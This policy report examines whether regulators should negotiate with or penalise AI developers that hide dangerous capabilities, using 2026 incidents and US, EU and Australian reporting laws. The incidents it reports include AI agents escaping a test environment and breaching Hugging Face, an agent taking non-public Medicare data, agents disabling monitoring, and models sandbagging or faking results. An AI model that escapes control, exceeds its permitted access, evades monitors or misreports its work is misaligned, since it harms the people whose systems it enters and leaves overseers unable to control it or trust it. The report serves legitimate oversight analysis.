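# Whether to negotiate with an AI developer that has concealed a dangerous capability

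## What counts as concealing a dangerous capability, and what would there be to negotiate?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these models' capabilities are dangerous. A model may be able to break into computer networks unaided, or give expert help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Several governments now require developers to report on these risks to an overseer. In this report, an overseer is any body with a duty to know about the risks or a claim to be told: a regulator, an attorney general, a legislature, a government testing institute, or one day perhaps a treaty inspectorate.

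An overseer that learns a developer has hidden such a capability, or an incident that revealed one, can seek a penalty, open talks, or do both. If it does both, it has to decide which comes first and whether progress in the talks should lower the penalty. One reason to talk is that the developer holds the model and the test records, and employs most of the people who understand them. Another is that the model remains dangerous while a lawsuit runs. But if the overseer negotiates, other developers may learn that hiding a danger puts them in a position to bargain over it. Governments have faced versions of this choice with states that hid nuclear programmes and companies that hid defects in their products.

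The strength of either case depends on what the developer did. Concealment means knowingly withholding or misstating information that the developer owed to an overseer, or that an overseer had asked for. In the AI disputes of 2026, it has usually been unclear whether the developer acted knowingly, whether it was obliged to disclose the information, or both.

### How a developer comes to know more than its overseer

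Developers use frontier models internally before releasing them to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write research code, generate training data, evaluate other models and maintain the developer's own infrastructure. Anthropic says its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's development. It also said in June 2026 that Claude, its family of models, wrote over 80% of its internal code, as reported in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. By the time a model is released, the developer's staff have long experience of how it behaves when nobody is steering it, while outsiders have almost none.

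The developer also runs the tests. It picks the tasks and decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. For some tests it uses a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the refusals and filters of the public product and so shows more of what the model can do. An outsider with access only to the public version is testing a weaker version.

Some outsiders get more access by arrangement with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests), and the testers found ways around them. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that outside scrutiny improves safety practice, and they seem right.

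Regulators receive less detail through legally required disclosures. California's main statute on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but sets no minimum content for the summary. According to Transformer, a single AI Science Advisor reviews the filings, and an earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but legislators dropped that provision after companies fought it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to describe how they use a model, including to build and oversee other models, but it also doesn't specify which facts about internal use they must include.

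### Four situations that look alike from outside

When a worrying incident comes to light some time after it happened, at least four different things may lie behind the delay.

A developer that did not disclose a dangerous capability may not have known about it. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected this. A developer that did not know about a capability has not concealed it, though it may have been careless, and carelessness can deserve a penalty.

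The developer may have known and reported late. An unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Transformer, OpenAI appears to have disclosed this publicly at least ten weeks later. The length of such a delay does not show whether the cause was a slow investigation, embarrassment or an abandoned plan to say nothing. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so when a developer is silent in public, outsiders cannot tell whether it reported promptly to its regulator or not at all.

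A developer has concealed a dangerous capability in the full sense only if it knew about the capability and withheld or misstated that fact. An example would be a company whose own tests show that a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, but which files a summary saying the tests found nothing of concern. Outside AI, the standard example is Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. People have alleged or feared such conduct by frontier AI developers far more often than anyone has proven it.

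The model itself may also have misled the developer. METR reported that an AI model asked to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. Researchers call a related behaviour "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A developer that passes on the results of such a test misinforms its overseer in good faith. The developer has as much reason as the overseer to want the truth, so talks between them look more like a joint investigation than a negotiation.

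A case can move between these categories. If a developer owes its overseer a report and discovers on Monday that its model has been gaming the tests, it is still innocent on Monday. If it then decides to keep quiet, it is concealing something by the time the report is due. The moment of discovery therefore matters, and the statutes define it differently. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers a reportable incident. New York's runs from when the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). New York's wording is better suited to catching a company that delays reaching a conclusion in order to delay the deadline.

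### The forms concealment can take

The simplest way to conceal a dangerous capability is to withhold test results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, along with the results, when they release a new model. They may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years. So a gap in a published document doesn't prove concealment. The unredacted copy matters more, because an investigator who obtains it can compare what the company knew with what it published.

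Deliberately weak testing is much harder to establish as concealment. SB 53's quarterly reporting duty covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company gains by skipping it or doing it badly. Reasonable lawyers will disagree about whether choosing not to find out what a model can do counts as "knowingly withholding". The evidence would probably lie in internal messages, or in a mismatch between the tests the company ran and those its published safety framework had promised. That mismatch is itself punishable under SB 53.

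A developer can also keep an internal model undeclared. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that only employees use triggers no such report, however capable it is. New York's amended law will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, but the listed items are the company's name, addresses, owners and contact persons, not its models. Staying silent about an internal model is therefore lawful in many circumstances. It becomes concealment when the developer leaves the model's risks out of a required summary, or denies the model's existence to an overseer with a right to ask.

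Lastly, a developer can fail to report an incident. Victims sometimes disclose it first. Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. Employees can also report incidents. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger or a violation, but it protects only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who notice something have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

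### Reporting duties and the price of breaking them

US states have legislated before the federal government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they define a "critical safety incident" identically. Every frontier developer must report these incidents and publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summarising assessments of catastrophic risk, and the main penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company can therefore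 be required to report an incident but face no fine under these provisions if it fails to do so.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 101 sets the fines.

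| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
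| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent (engrossed bill) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 101 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois deadlines come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded enactment. The penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which describes the enacted law.

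The maximum fines in the American laws are low, and legislators deliberately reduced them. SB 53 originally set a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum is now $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. A company with $20 billion in revenue faces the same $1 million maximum in California, compared with $600 million in the EU.

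All four laws cover false statements as well as missing reports. The three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose model had deceived it could rely on that exemption. In the EU, the European Commission can request documents and information, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to supply them or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can fine a provider for a misleading answer even if the provider had no duty to volunteer the fact.

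That matters because much of what an overseer would want to know falls outside the duty to volunteer information. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. Two require death or injury, after either a theft of the model or a loss of control over it. The third requires a catastrophe that has actually happened, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. None of the three covers the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody. According to the California committee analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm."

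The remaining kind of incident is one in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may simply have used every means available to finish the task. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking skill but, as far as anyone knows, not an attack on a real company. They think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because the financial loss was limited and no one was injured. They conclude that the incident was arguably not reportable under any of the three laws.

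That last step is open to dispute. The statutes list unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both, so a prosecutor could argue that the breach demonstrated exactly the risk legislators had in mind. But if two specialists in AI law can read the text and be doubtful, a developer's lawyers can do the same in good faith, and a good-faith reading of an unclear duty is weak grounds for a charge of concealment. The test is also somewhat circular, because the facts that would show whether an incident qualifies are often the facts a report is supposed to bring out.

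Even a report that complies with the law may contain very little. A developer could meet California's requirements in four sentences that give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use.

### What talks could be about

From here on, "talks" means any exchange aimed at agreeing on facts, remedies or penalties. Talks need not include a concession, which is something of value that the violator gains from them, such as a smaller fine or continued access to a market. Whether they include one depends largely on which of four possible subjects the parties are discussing.

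The parties can use talks to establish facts. After the Hugging Face breach, the researcher Stephen Casper and others drew up questions that could not be answered from the public record, and Arnold and Llerena collect them. How hard was the test environment to escape? What instructions and incentives did the agents have? How did the agents' safeguards differ from those of the public models? How long did OpenAI take to notice, and had anything similar happened before? Charnock and colleagues list comparable questions about hidden capabilities: how far internal models exceed public ones in fields such as cyber-offence, how long they run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to train a model to fool its monitors.

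Talks can also aim to contain the danger. The developer might suspend the model, give fewer people access to it, secure its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) or warn companies that the model may have attacked. The parties can also agree on remedies that govern the developer's later conduct, such as stricter testing, outside auditors and regular reports on internal models. These remedies can go further than the statutes do. In Illinois, for instance, auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good. Finally, the parties can negotiate the penalty, including its size and whether the developer admits fault.

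An overseer can reasonably agree to talk about facts and containment while refusing to discuss the penalty. Information and containment are useful whoever is to blame, are more useful the sooner the overseer gets them, and don't require it to give anything up. In California, the overseer may also have no other way to get them. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty but gives nobody the power to order a developer to switch off a model. Transformer notes that even the governor could not compel a company to act on an alarming internal-risk report. OpenAI acted voluntarily when it withdrew the model behind the GitHub incident and later brought it back with better safeguards. The EU has more power, since the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. The Commission can also accept binding commitments after a structured dialogue.

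A penalty is different because it punishes the concealment itself. Other developers can see what penalty the violator received, and a reduction available only after discovery lowers the expected penalty for hiding the next capability. An overseer that settles the penalty before it has the facts is relying on the violator's own description of the violation, and it gives up its main source of leverage over whatever the developer has not yet disclosed. Remedies fall somewhere between. A stricter testing regime burdens the developer, but the developer may offer to accept one in exchange for a smaller fine, and the overseer then has to decide whether the added safety justifies the reduction.

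Some American state laws help keep questions about an incident separate from negotiations over penalties by assigning them to different agencies. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so an emergency official who asks a developer what happened cannot bargain over a fine. New York splits the work similarly between an office in its financial regulator and its attorney general. The engrossed Illinois bill sends incident reports to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, and in the EU the Commission both asks the questions and imposes the fines, so there the separation depends on how officials act.

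The separation also has a weakness, because facts that a company supplies to contain a danger are evidence in a later penalty case. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it does not bar the Attorney General from using them. A developer with something serious to hide may therefore refuse to discuss the facts until it knows what penalty it would face, and an overseer that will not discuss penalties may get no talks at all.

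## What have overseers done when AI developers disclosed late?

In 2026 the Australian government and the state of California responded differently after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. Australia questioned the company, sought no penalty and began planning a new law. California opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and sued. The comparison is unusually close because both responses concerned some of the same conduct, though the two governments had different laws. Neither has shown that OpenAI set out to hide a dangerous capability. Australian ministers complain that OpenAI told them late. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that it misled the public about its safeguards and then withheld information from his investigators.

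### What OpenAI knew, and when

The attack on Hugging Face in July lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit, reports OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If that is right, OpenAI concealed nothing during those days. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew something and kept quiet, which would not be true if it only missed them. The state has alleged both, presumably because it can't yet prove which one happened.

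The Australian breach was smaller, and its dates are much better documented. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, built a timeline from them. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

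| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has an internal record of the breach by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security staff find the email |
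| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the national signals-intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |
| 6 October | 109 | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | 144 | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of its review |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for most of the first 54 days. It found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next 29 days count as late disclosure because the company had recorded the breach but had not told the victim. Information Age also covered the October hearing, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted a fuller picture. He said it had since learned that it should warn people even with partial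 information.

That explanation is plausible, though a company that had spent the month deciding whether to say anything might offer the same one. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it then wrote to Services Australia unprompted and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach otherwise. Nobody else had noticed it, so OpenAI could easily have concealed it.

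Still, OpenAI reported the incident in an odd way. It wrote to an address where members of the public send tips about security flaws, and it described the matter as a "security vulnerability". An outside researcher who had found a flaw in a government website might write that way, but here OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to get in. The email did say that an OpenAI model had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI sent it mid-morning San Francisco time, so its arrival at 2.42am in Canberra doesn't suggest secrecy.

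Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of news reports, mentions that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the government was formally notified. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach in August. If Altman knew about it and didn't tell Marles, the delay looks somewhat more like concealment. If nobody had told Altman, OpenAI had a problem with its internal reporting. An investigator with access to the company's messages could quickly establish whether he knew.

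The government caused the last nine days of delay before the Prime Minister's office heard about the incident. Staff checked the public inbox once a day, a weekend passed, and the agency first rated the incident as low-impact. A legal deadline would have made the developer send its email sooner, but the email would have gone to the same inbox unless the law also named a better contact.

### Australia kept talking

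Once the email reached the right people, Australian agencies were in frequent contact with OpenAI. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital-intelligence agency, approached OpenAI's local staff on 16 September and helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. Services Australia held several discussions with the company on 19 September. These talks dealt with facts and containment and did not cover penalties.

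The agency's staff also checked OpenAI's account against their own server logs, to see whether the agent had done more than the notification described. This was independent verification, since OpenAI did not control the logs. It was possible because the agent had left traces on a government server. If a developer discovers in its own laboratory that a model can help design a pathogen, the government has no such logs to check.

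Some of the messages concern publicity. On 18 September a ministerial staffer noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents overseas and was promising to publish new ones within six or twelve business days. The staffer asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied in a text message that he would seek a commitment from OpenAI to publish nothing about it "without mutual agreement". He had a respectable reason, since his team was still repairing the system. But eight days after the agency received a late disclosure, he was trying to negotiate a further delay in telling the public. An overseer that keeps its talks private can develop its own reasons for silence, especially when it has been slow to act.

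The public hearing on 6 October was much less comfortable for the company. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough", and the company had already apologised to Australians in a blog post the week before. By then it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving "misaligned" agents, meaning agents that took actions their users did not intend. To look for more incidents, it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no others involving Australian websites. The committee learned a lot from this testimony, but nearly all of it was the company's own account of its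 conduct.

Anthropic, whose agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, testified on the same day. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, and that it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report. They conceded that they currently report at their own discretion, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. A duty that binds every developer may suit a company that already intends to report, because its competitors could no longer gain by staying silent.

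### Why there was no penalty

The Associated Press said it was unclear whether the OpenAI agent's access was illegal, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), although Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. Nobody found that OpenAI had broken the law, but the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia, as the victim, could presumably have made a report. By the evening of 18 September, before the planned call with OpenAI's security team, the agency's minister already had a written submission saying that the breach had no regulatory implications.

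The harm was also limited. The government found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and Arab 48 relays that the information the agent took later became public anyway. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor but completely unacceptable. According to Head Topics, OpenAI will probably face no consequences.

This makes Australia a poor test of whether engagement works better than punishment. The government had no penalty ready to waive in exchange for OpenAI's cooperation, so OpenAI risked very little by testifying. The case does show that a developer may talk fairly freely, and even apologise, when it has little reason to expect a fine.

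There is also little sign that OpenAI gained a concession elsewhere. Okaz reports that Canberra refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training and told them to negotiate licences with the rights holders, although both companies had told the inquiry that Australia would need to change its copyright law to attract investment in training there. Key Australian security agencies want frontier developers to train models in the country because they hope this will give the government "access and influence" over the technology, so the government might have been tempted to go easy on a late report in the hope of a data centre.

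### Australia's answer was a law for next time

In September, after OpenAI's notification, Albanese's government commissioned a rapid review of the response to the breach. The Prime Minister's department ran it with the security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, the agency that had been breached. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents. Outsiders therefore can't compare the government's account of the delay with OpenAI's.

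The recommendations are weaker than some headlines suggest. The third asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, this creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. The government says it will go further in a bill planned for 2027, which would set up a regulator able to fine companies. Developers would have to secure their models, manage severe risks, admit independent evaluators, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The government has not announced the size of the fines, but it expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

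Officials will also study a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". To prove that a company concealed a capability, a prosecutor must show what it knew, and the company holds most of that evidence. For an offence of failing to prevent harm, the question is usually whether the company took reasonable precautions, which is easier to establish from outside. But the new offence could make developers more reluctant to report, since each report would describe a possible crime.

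Marles said the review's central recommendations included engaging with frontier companies. He argued that Australia could not avoid the technology and had to engage to shape it. Australia dealt with OpenAI's late disclosure through talks and left penalties for lateness to a future law. Whether that deters anyone will depend on the bill, which could still change.

### California had already made a deal with OpenAI

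Bonta's office had negotiated with OpenAI before any of these incidents. The company, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure, and the office investigated the plan for a year and a half because charitable assets were at stake. In October 2025, Bonta said that "extensive negotiations" had secured concessions (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California. In return, it could go ahead with the restructuring.

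The agreement was binding and included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Those details come from Politico's reporting, as relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nobody had accused OpenAI of hiding a dangerous capability at that point, so the deal can't have rewarded it for doing so. The deal does provide some evidence on whether a promise obtained in talks changes what a developer does. OpenAI got its new structure straight away, before the public could see whether the safety commitments would work. About nine months after the agreement, its agents attacked Hugging Face.

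That sequence doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the agreement, because the committee may have reviewed the models and misjudged the risk. But the arrangement depended on people inside the company to catch the problem, and critics were uneasy about it before the breach. By May 2026, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI wanted Bonta to examine whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. Coalition member Teri Olle urged him to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI" before the company went public, according to an announcement by Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

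### From investigation to lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta said in early September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and was now formally investigating the Hugging Face breach. The office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company would provide information and looked forward to continuing to work with the office. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC.

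The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting its agents into other people's systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The complaint's caption cites those two bodies of law but not SB 53, the state's frontier AI statute. The reason may be the doubt, which Arnold and Llerena raised, over whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the breach. The state could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

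Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. He also wants the company to return money or property acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the practices he describes and pay penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents once for each of the two named defendants would give $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count far more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. Even so, an order on testing or a large claim on profits would probably hurt the company more.

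The allegations that come closest to concealment concern OpenAI's response to the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office also says that the company has not answered "detailed questions". If a court accepts these allegations, OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas will count as concealment, whatever the company knew before July.

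Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports this reply.

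The first half of this is partly right. Anthropic's agents have broken into other organisations' sites too, and the suit does not name Anthropic. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so a second case may follow. It could also be reasonable to sue first over an attack by hundreds of agents.

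The claim to have cooperated is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI could have attended many meetings and still handed over little new information, so both sides could be describing the same events honestly. Seven weeks is also not very long for a large company to answer a broad subpoena. A judge who sees the requests and replies will be able to tell whether OpenAI was slow or obstructive. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

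### Other states wrote letters or sued over different harms

After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency and asserted that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A letter costs less than a lawsuit and lets the company answer voluntarily, but unlike a subpoena it doesn't compel an answer. Pennsylvania's announcement also refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, but the agents escaped from a test, and one of the two models behind them had never been public. The wording may just be loose, but an overseer unsure of such basic facts has an obvious reason to talk to the developer.

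Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT while "concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings". This allegation of deliberate concealment is more direct than anything Australia has said, but it concerns harm to people who use a public chatbot, not a hidden ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons. The Associated Press reported that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over such harms. The suits matter to the Hugging Face case mainly because a company facing so many plaintiffs will have its lawyers read every answer it gives to any of them.

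### When a company's own reports turn up in a complaint

The most quoted number in California's case came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint describes this as something that OpenAI "recently admitted", and Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been much milder than the Hugging Face attack, but someone who read only Bonta's statement would probably assume otherwise.

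Other developers will notice how the state used the figure. What they should learn depends on whether OpenAI volunteered it or gave it in answer to a subpoena, which the complaint's opening pages don't make clear. Investigators issue subpoenas to gather evidence, so no company could be surprised to see a compelled answer in a lawsuit. If OpenAI volunteered the figure in an informal conversation, the next company's lawyers will advise against doing the same. American courts generally don't let one side use what the other said in settlement talks to prove liability, but that protection doesn't normally extend to a company's answers to an investigator.

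OpenAI gave Bonta's lawyers a total without describing the incidents, so they knew the problem was large but not what it consisted of. A full answer might not have kept the company out of court. The state's two main claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about its safeguards. Much of that conduct was over before the investigators asked their first question, and a complete list of incidents would have given them more evidence of it. Bonta's lawyers could still say that OpenAI got into trouble by telling them too little, which would suggest that a developer should come forward early and tell everything.

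The complaint also cites OpenAI's public reports, according to the Associated Press. One is the company's October disclosure that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Another is a research report, published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other developers and outside researchers need to know both things. If publishing such findings mainly gives plaintiffs evidence, a company may withhold later ones.

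Penalties for late disclosure could also discourage developers from looking for incidents in the first place. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records, and two days of the wider search cost more than the $1 million maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. A developer that never searched would have a shorter list of incidents, might face a weaker complaint, and could truthfully say it knew of no others. The danger to the public would be the same or greater, because the organisations whose systems the agents had entered would not learn of the breaches.

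This doesn't mean Bonta was wrong to use the figure. If a state could never sue a company based on what the company had told it, any company could gain immunity by confessing to a little. The suit is also too recent for there to be any evidence about what developers now report or withhold. OpenAI said after the filing that it would continue to share information with his office.

The Medicare breach also appears in the California case. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint cites the access to non-public data on Australian government websites. The Australian government sought no penalty for that breach, and its police opened no investigation. OpenAI had since discussed the incident publicly, so California could learn of it without confidential files. But the company's decision to email Services Australia, which Kwon thought might be the only reason anyone found out, has now contributed to a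 claim for penalties in San Francisco. Australia could decide how to treat OpenAI's report, but not what another overseer would do with the same facts.

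## Does agreeing to talk reward the concealment?

Australia had no penalty to give away when it questioned OpenAI, so its talks could not reduce the penalty for late disclosure. An overseer that can impose a serious penalty risks more by negotiating. Suppose it learns that a developer hid test results showing that a model can help people make a pathogen, and it agrees to negotiate. The developer keeps selling the model during the talks, then accepts some outside testing and pays a fraction of the fine that a court might have imposed. A developer that had reported the same results on the day it got them would have had no extra months of sales and nothing to bargain with. Other developers can read the settlement, so the next one to get alarming test results will know roughly what penalty to expect for hiding them.

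Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. In *Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond*, Noronha (2024) reports a 175% rise over a decade in incidents in which hostile governments and terrorist groups seized Americans, and he blames Washington for "rewarding hostage-takers with political and monetary concessions". Concessions could explain that rise, but so could worsening relations with hostile governments, and Noronha was writing to change the policy. Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations in statistical studies of kidnapping, but it helps to work out first how large a concession has to be before it does any harm.

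### How large a discount makes hiding pay

The standard calculation comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, started from the premise that a state has to spend money to get its laws obeyed. In the simplest version of his approach, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A developer will hide a capability when

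G > p × F

where G is what it gains by hiding the capability instead of disclosing it, p is the chance that the overseer finds out, and F is the penalty if it does.

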